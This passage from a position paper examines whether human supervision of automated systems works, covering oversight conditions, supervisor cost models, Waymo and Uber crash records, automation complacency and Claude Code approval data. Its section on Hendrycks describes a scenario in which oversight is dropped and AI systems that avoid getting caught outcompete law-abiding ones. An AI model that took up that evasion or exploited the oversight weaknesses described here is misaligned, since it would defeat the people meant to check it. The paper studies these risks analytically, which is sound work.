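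This is a position paper, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. Some of the evidence for mental decline comes from people writing essays with AI, which is quite different from supervising an agent. Experiments by the psychologist Nicolas Spatola are closer to supervision. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that systems giving direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that this reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors later.

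Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

### Does oversight fail, or only bad oversight?

If breaks and better interfaces would help, much of the evidence against oversight may be evidence against doing it badly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, defend roughly this position. They hold that an overseer who meets all four of their conditions is effective, and that one who lacks any of them is not:

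- *Causal power* takes different forms. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants the power to disregard its output may be enough. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* includes knowing which action would reduce the risk, as well as recognising it.
- *Self-control* can fail even in a rested overseer, if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
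- *Fitting intentions* can give way when roles conflict, as they may for a recruiter who must find the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they can be used to recognise a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island had causal power and presumably wanted to prevent a meltdown, but they lacked epistemic access. By this test they were not effective overseers, and it was unfair to treat them as fully responsible.

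Sterz and colleagues describe the research on oversight as mixed, citing cases where operators caught a machine's errors and a promising way of dividing the work. The machine produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. A person picks from the set if it has several answers, and the machine decides if it has only one. On some tasks, this has led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

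The workshops run by Faas and colleagues also suggest that how people organise the work matters. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on the AI's known weaknesses or on borderline cases. But this was a small study of how people experienced the task, so it doesn't show that these strategies catch more errors.

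In Michigan, a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but human review seems to have made wrong accusations much less common, though the system was still too inaccurate to use.

The defenders' account has its own weakness. If effective oversight means meeting the four conditions, then every failure shows only that a condition was missing, and no number of failures could count against oversight itself. The practical question is whether real workplaces can meet the conditions. Green calls the extent to which better design could help an open empirical question, and that seems right. The evidence shows that oversight often fails under existing rules and working conditions, but not that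 it must fail.

One of Green's objections applies even if oversight works perfectly. A reviewer who corrects every error in a surveillance system can't make it acceptable to people who object to the surveillance itself, and may make the system harder for them to get rid of. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness as reducing risk, so their four conditions don't settle whether anyone should use the system.

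Meeting the conditions is also expensive. Both sides favour having reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer, but a reviewer who does this properly takes at least as long as one working without the machine. An employer who bought the machine to save that time has a reason to skip this step.

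## The case for removing the person, and the claim that competition does so regardless

Careful supervision costs money, and many opponents of staffing mandates think the law should take that cost into account. Industry groups, free-market institutes and some regulators argue that a mandate should end once the machine is shown to be at least as safe without a human supervisor. More pessimistic writers think mandates make little difference. They argue that a firm that pays for supervision loses business to firms that don't, so firms remove the supervisor whether or not that is safe. Both positions depend on how a supervisor's wage compares with the losses the supervisor prevents.

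### When a supervisor is worth the wage

An employer who cared only about money would keep a supervisor as long as

failures per hour × catch rate × loss per failure > hourly wage

Suppose a machine fails once in 100,000 hours, the supervisor catches 80% of failures in time, and each uncaught failure costs $10 million. On average the supervisor prevents losses of 1/100,000 × 0.8 × $10,000,000 = $80 an hour, so the job is worth keeping at a wage of $50 an hour.

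But the firm may not bear the whole loss. If injured strangers or taxpayers bear half of it, the supervisor saves the firm only $40 an hour, less than the $50 the supervisor costs, so the firm removes someone society would be better off keeping. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, the supervisor prevents only $8 of losses an hour, and both the firm and society would do better to spend the $50 on something else.

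The break-even failure rate is the wage divided by the product of the catch rate and the loss. That is one failure in 160,000 hours for society and one in 80,000 for the firm, which bears half the loss. A mandate makes society better off only if the machine's failure rate is between those two. If the machine fails more often than once in 80,000 hours, the firm keeps the supervisor without any law, and if it fails less often than once in 160,000, a mandate wastes money. A machine that keeps improving will eventually leave the range where a mandate helps.

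A supervisor can also cause accidents. If this one wrongly takes over once in a million hours, at the same cost of $10 million, that adds $10 an hour in losses. The supervisor is still worth $70 an hour with the original machine, but does $2 of net harm an hour with the improved one, so the firm should then remove them even if they work for free.

### The objection to two-person train crews

The National Taxpayers Union, a free-market group that filed a brief against the two-person train crew rule, claims in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data show a second person is necessary. It also reports that the dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, criticised the Federal Railroad Administration for leaving the extra labour costs out of its cost-benefit analysis. An analysis that omits those costs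 can't show whether the benefits of a second person justify the added wages.

The majority held that the regulator could act without waiting for more data and without explaining why it had changed its position from previous administrations. That change means the view that the law shouldn't fix crew sizes has had supporters inside the agency too.

There isn't enough data to show either that a second person prevents accidents or that one person is enough. The dispute is largely about which side has to prove its case. That matters a lot when accidents are rare, because there may never be enough of them to prove either one.

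The National Taxpayers Union also argues that the rule will deter new technology that would improve safety and efficiency. This is plausible, because a railway that must employ two people per train regardless of its equipment gains less from equipment that could do one person's job. The size of the effect is unclear, since better equipment can also save fuel and prevent accidents.

### Waymo's crash record

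The best evidence for removing the person comes from Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study after peer review.

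The comparison group is human-driven vehicles in the same counties in 2023, adjusted to match where and when Waymo's cars drive. The adjustment matters because Waymo does proportionally four times as much of its driving overnight as people do. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. Against this benchmark, Waymo's cars were involved in:

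- 82% fewer crashes with any injury (95% confidence interval: 77% to 88%)
- 86% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (80% to 93%)
- 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

The adjustment raises the human crash rate by a factor of between 1.41 and 1.71, but it doesn't account for the whole result. Even if you divide the benchmark by 1.71, Waymo has about 69% fewer injury crashes.

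Waymo's own researchers did this study, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has reached a similar result. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure depends partly on judgement, because the researchers had to decide which of the many minor incidents a human driver would have reported. It also varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

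*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, cites an analysis of liability insurance claims that also found substantial reductions. Claims don't depend on police reports, so the analysis gives some reassurance that the result isn't an artefact of police reporting.

Waymo has since reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was in rear-end collisions. Streetsblog USA reports that in the insurers' study Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so many of the remaining collisions are probably other drivers hitting a Waymo.

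All this shows that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but not whether they would crash even less with a person supervising them, which is the relevant question for a safety-driver mandate. Of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes, 25 happened under human supervision, but the insurers' study gives no mileage for supervised driving, so we can't use it to compare crash rates with and without a supervisor.

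If the cars average 15 mph, an assumption for city traffic, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about one every 100,000 hours. Paying a safety driver $50 an hour for that long would cost roughly $5 million. By the break-even formula, even a driver who prevented every injury crash would be worth the wage only if those crashes caused an average loss of at least that much. The average is probably far lower, since serious injuries are a tiny share of the total. For these cars on these streets, the economic case for a mandatory safety driver looks weak.

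That conclusion is narrow. The benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says that fatal crashes are still too rare to compare directly. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober professional would be a harder standard to beat. A collision count also leaves out cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching it. Waymo's cars can receive guidance from remote staff, so even this record doesn't show how they would perform without human help.

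It also doesn't cover other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but its competitors don't, so, as IIHS points out, we can't know how often their vehicles crash. A law that ended the mandate for any machine proven safe would therefore need to require companies to report mileage as well as crashes.

### What the formula leaves out

An average loss of $10 million per failure may not account for rare catastrophes. The improved machine fails once in a million hours. If one in 100 of those failures costs $10 billion, the average loss rises to about $110 million, and the supervisor is worth $88 an hour to society. But a firm with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that in a catastrophe. If it also bears half the cost of ordinary failures, the supervisor is worth only about $8 an hour to the firm.

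People would be slow to correct the mistake from experience, because this catastrophe happens on average once in 100 million hours. At 15 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 18 million hours, and a record of that length would have only a one-in-six chance of containing such an event.

The formula also treats each failure as separate. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, while a faulty update can affect every car in a fleet within the same hour. Simultaneous failures don't change the average loss if the damage simply adds up, but they raise it if hospitals can't cope with the casualties, or if a person who watches ten machines has to deal with all ten at once.

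Supervisors are also hard to bring back once a firm removes them. Training a replacement may take years, and fewer people will know how to teach the job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task by using AI agents may never develop the basic skills needed to take over when the automation fails.

These omissions favour keeping the supervisor, but the formula also holds the catch rate constant, and Bainbridge's argument implies that the rate falls as the machine improves. If a tenfold improvement in the machine also cuts the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the supervisor's value falls from $80 an hour to $4, rather than to the $8 the formula gives. A supervisor who catches almost nothing also offers little protection against a catastrophe.

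### Rasmussen's model of drift

The argument so far has assumed that somebody decides, at a definite moment, whether to keep the supervisor, but the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought that organisations usually become less safe without any such decision. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as moving around in a space with three limits: bankruptcy, more work than the staff can bear, and accidents.

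Managers ask for more output at lower cost to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to push the work toward the limit of safe performance. People constantly feel the financial and workload limits through budgets and tiredness, but they often discover the safety limit only when they cross it. Small everyday variations in how people work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of particles, gradually become a drift toward that limit.

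Backup protections can hide this drift. If a plant has four safeguards and someone stops maintaining one, nothing happens that day, so the shortcut looks harmless. People elsewhere in the plant may be neglecting another safeguard for the same reason. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. He traced how decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable combined to make the accident possible. The people who made those decisions worked separately and couldn't see their combined effect.

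A human supervisor is often one of these backups. Rasmussen's model suggests that cost pressure will usually weaken a supervision rule in practice before anyone proposes to repeal it. The supervisor skips one check on a busy day, nothing goes wrong, and skipping it becomes routine.

Rasmussen didn't think accidents were inevitable. He wanted organisations to make the limit of safe performance visible and teach people how to work near it. He was less hopeful about widening the safety margin, because people tend to use it up. This matters for the argument about safer machines, since a firm may respond to a more reliable machine by running it faster or in worse conditions.

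The model's weakness is that it has no equation and doesn't predict how fast drift occurs. Even if a rule holds for thirty years, a supporter can say that the drift hasn't reached the limit yet.

### The normalisation of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how such a drift can feel reasonable to the people involved. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers assumed that hot gas wouldn't damage the rings, but after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one.

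Engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged that enough margin remained, and continued the flights. Later flights brought more damage, which they repeatedly accepted as within tolerable limits. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it once regarded as a warning sign.

The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers reversed the recommendation. Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the safety rules, and that years of accepting damage had changed what they considered an acceptable risk. She rejects the popular account that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

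The shuttle had completed 24 missions by then, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A vehicle that fails on average once in ten launches still has about an 8% chance of completing 24 in a row. Months without an intervention can similarly mislead a firm about whether it still needs a supervisor.

Vaughan's account complicates the claim that competition removes the person. NASA did compete with the European company Arianespace for commercial satellite launches, but as a government agency it wouldn't have gone bankrupt if it had lost them. Much of the pressure on it came from its own schedule and budget. Cost pressure can apparently weaken safety even where no competitor threatens an organisation's survival. But Vaughan and Rasmussen both worked backwards from disasters, and organisations that noticed the drift and corrected it rarely become case studies, so their work shows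 how protections can erode but is much weaker evidence of how often they do.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives competition a much larger role. He argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads, and that AI systems will meet these conditions. He expects companies to use many different systems, copy the ones that work well and drop the rest, so that selection shapes the surviving systems whatever their designers intended.

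In his hypothetical scenario, people at a company check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". The company then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Its competitors have to follow or lose business.

Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems with weaker constraints. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to earn more. A mandate for human supervision would remove the advantage of dropping it if every firm obeyed, but if enforcement is weak, selection will favour the firms and systems that are best at appearing to comply. Hendrycks does think that people can resist these forces by designing AI systems' motivations, constraining their actions and building institutions that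 encourage cooperation.

The analogy with biology is limited because companies, unlike genes, can lobby for laws against their rivals and be made to pay damages, and regulators and courts can change which traits help a company succeed. Selection explains why unsupervised systems would spread if they were cheaper, but whether they are cheaper depends partly on the law.

### Gradual disempowerment

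A broader version of the argument covers those laws too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight wars. If AI can do these jobs, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests. People could lose their influence permanently without any AI system trying to seize power.

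The economic part of the argument is that companies that maintain strict human oversight face a "significant competitive disadvantage". AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them for the price of computing power. Employers also pay taxes and social contributions on human labour but not on AI, so in the break-even formula a supervisor's value has to cover these as well as the wage. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. This would leave fewer people able to supervise the machines and make replacing those people look even more sensible.

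Companies that gain from automation can use the profits to influence governments and public opinion. A mandate is therefore less secure than it looks in the formula, where the law is fixed and the firm only responds to it.

Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps that could buy time for better solutions. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. And if only some countries adopt the rule, the others may become richer and more powerful.

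Much of this is a forecast, which the paper supports with historical analogies and reasoning about incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled at a level where it still made frequent and expensive mistakes, firms would have their own reasons to keep people checking it. The forecast about oversight depends on the same assumption, because strict oversight is a disadvantage only if it costs a firm more than the errors it prevents.

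### Formal models of over-automation

Two economic models from 2026 make parts of the argument more precise. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers firms that replace workers who are also customers. Each firm keeps all the wages it saves, but its layoffs reduce spending at every firm. In a simplified case with ten equal firms, each bears roughly a tenth of the lost demand it causes. In the model, competing firms automate more than they would if they could agree on a common level, even when they can all foresee the consequences.

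The harm in this model is lost demand rather than accidents, so the model isn't direct evidence about supervisors. But the incentive is the same as in the break-even example, where the firm bears half the loss. The model also suggests that publishing better information about the risks won't be enough, because the firms in it already know what will happen.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the human in the loop as an unstable arrangement, because machines can produce more and more work while the supply of people able to check it grows slowly. Experts learn by doing routine work first, so automating junior jobs cuts off the supply of future checkers. For any fixed amount of oversight, there is a limit beyond which the machines' behaviour drifts from what people want, unless institutions increase their capacity to steer it.

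In the model, firms also keep the gains from automation while others bear the catastrophic risks, as in the example of the firm with $500 million in assets. More hopefully, institutions could use AI to make experiments cheaper and find talented people sooner, which might replace some of the lost training. The model also predicts that technology companies will increasingly sell outcomes and compete on how much risk they can absorb, which would give them a reason to pay for checking.

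### What each side can answer

Opponents of mandates can accept much of the economics and still reject the pessimism. In the break-even example, the firm removes the supervisor too early because it pays only half the loss. If the law made it pay the full $10 million, it would value the supervisor at $80 an hour and keep the job without a mandate until the machine had improved enough to justify removing the supervisor. On this view, the remedy is strict liability with compulsory insurance, and gradually using fewer people isn't a problem if the machines that replace them crash less.

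This is a good answer for accidents that are common enough to insure and easy to trace. It works less well when the damage exceeds what the firm and its insurer can pay, or when victims can't prove what caused their loss.

Those who expect competition to remove the person reply that a safety record from the trial period may overstate how safe the system will be ten years later. A company trying to end a mandate for human supervision has strong reasons to be careful while regulators are watching. Once the mandate is gone, competition puts the same pressure on maintenance, testing and remote staff. Regulators could make the exemption conditional on continued reporting and keep the power to bring the supervisor back, but that works only if somebody still knows how to do the job.

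Supporters of mandates respond to the claim about competition by arguing that a rule binding every competitor removes the disadvantage of complying. If all firms have to pay the $50 an hour, none can undercut the others by dropping the supervisor, and customers pay most of the cost through higher prices. A voluntary promise, like the pledges by AI laboratories to pause development, doesn't remove that disadvantage when rivals haven't made the same promise.

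How well this works depends on whether the rule covers the competition. A crew rule for trains doesn't apply to lorries carrying the same goods, and a national law doesn't bind foreign firms. A common rule also gives the industry a shared reason to fight it, as the railways have done through lawsuits and waiver requests. And it doesn't reduce the pressure from an organisation's own schedule and budget, which NASA also faced.

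Firms can also break the rule in secret, and the formula gives the fine needed to deter them. In the original example, a firm that drops the supervisor saves $50 an hour in wages and bears $40 in extra losses, so it gains $10. If inspectors detect one unsupervised hour in 100, a fine of just over $1,000 for each detected hour makes cheating unprofitable. With the machine that fails a tenth as often, the firm gains $46 an hour, so the fine has to exceed $4,600.

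The incentive to break the rule therefore grows as the machine improves. By then the rule will often have stopped being useful. But in the example with the rare $10 billion catastrophe, the firm gains about $42 an hour by breaking the rule even though the supervisor is worth $88 an hour to society.

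## Can the person notice a failure and act in time?

The break-even formula assumed that a supervisor catches 80% of a machine's failures. Measured catch rates range from about 20% to nearly 100%, depending largely on how the work is arranged. A supervisor also has to see the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs, which in a car may mean within two seconds.

### Experiments on watching machines

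During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report each double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

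Most supervisors also have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. They caught 33% when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

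People can watch a machine well, but they tend to stop when it behaves consistently and something else needs their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

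The review treats complacency and automation bias as closely related problems of attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate them by the kind of failure. A person shows complacency by missing a problem when the machine gives no warning, and automation bias by following the machine's wrong advice. A test that uses only one kind of failure can therefore misrepresent how well someone supervises.

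### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects doctors from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

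| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Every image came with a suggestion, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without one. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

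The experiment may also understate the problem, because almost a third of the suggestions in the second set were wrong, and errors that frequent would probably make users suspicious. A more accurate system would give them less reason to doubt it.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

An overseer's skill can also decline while the machine is working well, as Bainbridge predicted. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the introduction, the doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without.

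In the three months before they started using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so they no longer found an adenoma in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

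This was an observational study, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Hurried doctors may find less. The study is a warning that skills might decline within months, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from using AI.

### The crash in Tempe

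At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

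| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The laser sensor's classification changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle directly in its path and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
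| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

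Once the system recognised the emergency, its design prevented it from braking hard. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they added a one-second delay for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the system didn't brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

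An earlier alarm would hardly have helped. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began and needed about 68 feet to stop with full braking, so a driver would have had roughly a tenth of a second to react. The arrangement could work only if the operator saw the danger before the system detected it.

An attentive operator probably could have stopped the car in time. According to the NTSB, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a normal driver could have seen Herzberg from that point. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it hit her.

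Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

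Vasquez's distraction was a serious failure to do her job, but it was foreseeable. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and criticises Uber for lacking effective measures against it.

### The protections Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that the change came less than five months before the crash and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

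The tablet made recording events easier, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or see her using a phone. The second operator had been useful partly because they watched the first, and a calculation that treats the two as independent checks leaves this out.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

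Uber's managers could also have checked for phone use in footage from the inward-facing cameras that recorded operators, but they rarely did, and usually after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Vasquez had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of her before the crash.

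### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and declined to charge Uber as a corporation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" after Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

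This is a less clear-cut moral crumple zone than Three Mile Island, because Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes, while the operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information they needed. But the criminal case dealt with only one of the failures the NTSB identified, and the others were decisions by people who had more control over the test than she did.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people per car and a camera that alerted them if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes make another crash like this less likely, but Uber made them all at once, so the results can't show how much the extra person contributed.

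### AI agents that ask for permission

At Tempe the automated system didn't alert its operator until it was too late. AI coding agents often do the opposite and send the stream of requests that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

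A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking. If 93% of requests are reasonable, a careful user should approve 93%. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user could refuse those 10 and another 60 for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different approach. Someone who refused 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would catch fewer than one of the harmful requests on average.

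Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent rises from 5% among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

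In this report's terms, these users are moving from being in the loop to being on it. Anthropic thinks they haven't necessarily given up oversight, and that being able to intervene when it matters is enough. The Decoder is less convinced, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate is nearly double, but that is only four more interruptions per hundred turns.

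Users can also interrupt more often while catching a smaller share of errors. Suppose a new user interrupts five times in 100 turns and catches four of the five serious errors. Suppose an experienced user takes on harder work, which produces 15 serious errors in 100 turns, and interrupts nine times, catching eight of them. The catch rate falls from 80% to 53%, and the number of missed errors rises from one to seven.

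Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals, since a user who refuses an action at the prompt has no need to interrupt it later.

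Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident or skilled from the start than those who gave up after 20. All these figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the product and used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error. The study suggests that experienced users are selective about what they check, but don't always check the right things.

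Whether less frequent approval weakens oversight depends a lot on whether the action can be undone. A programmer can let an agent edit a file and restore the old version later, so stepping in only when something looks wrong may be a better use of attention than approving every edit. But interrupting the agent can't recall a confidential email it has already sent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions on its public API, the service through which other companies use its models, appear irreversible. If the software could identify these actions reliably, asking permission only for them would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read.

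Anthropic's data also shows less supervision of complex work. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks. But Claude Code pauses for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Those pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they can't protect the user from an error it makes confidently.

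### Which remedies raise the catch rate

Some experimental evidence supports having people judge before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the AI's explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may make such designs hard to sell.

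This remedy can also make people reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The remedy is therefore most useful where the machine is wrong fairly often or a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

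*Planted errors* help partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. No employer could put errors in half of the cases, though, and people who expect more errors also raise more false alarms.

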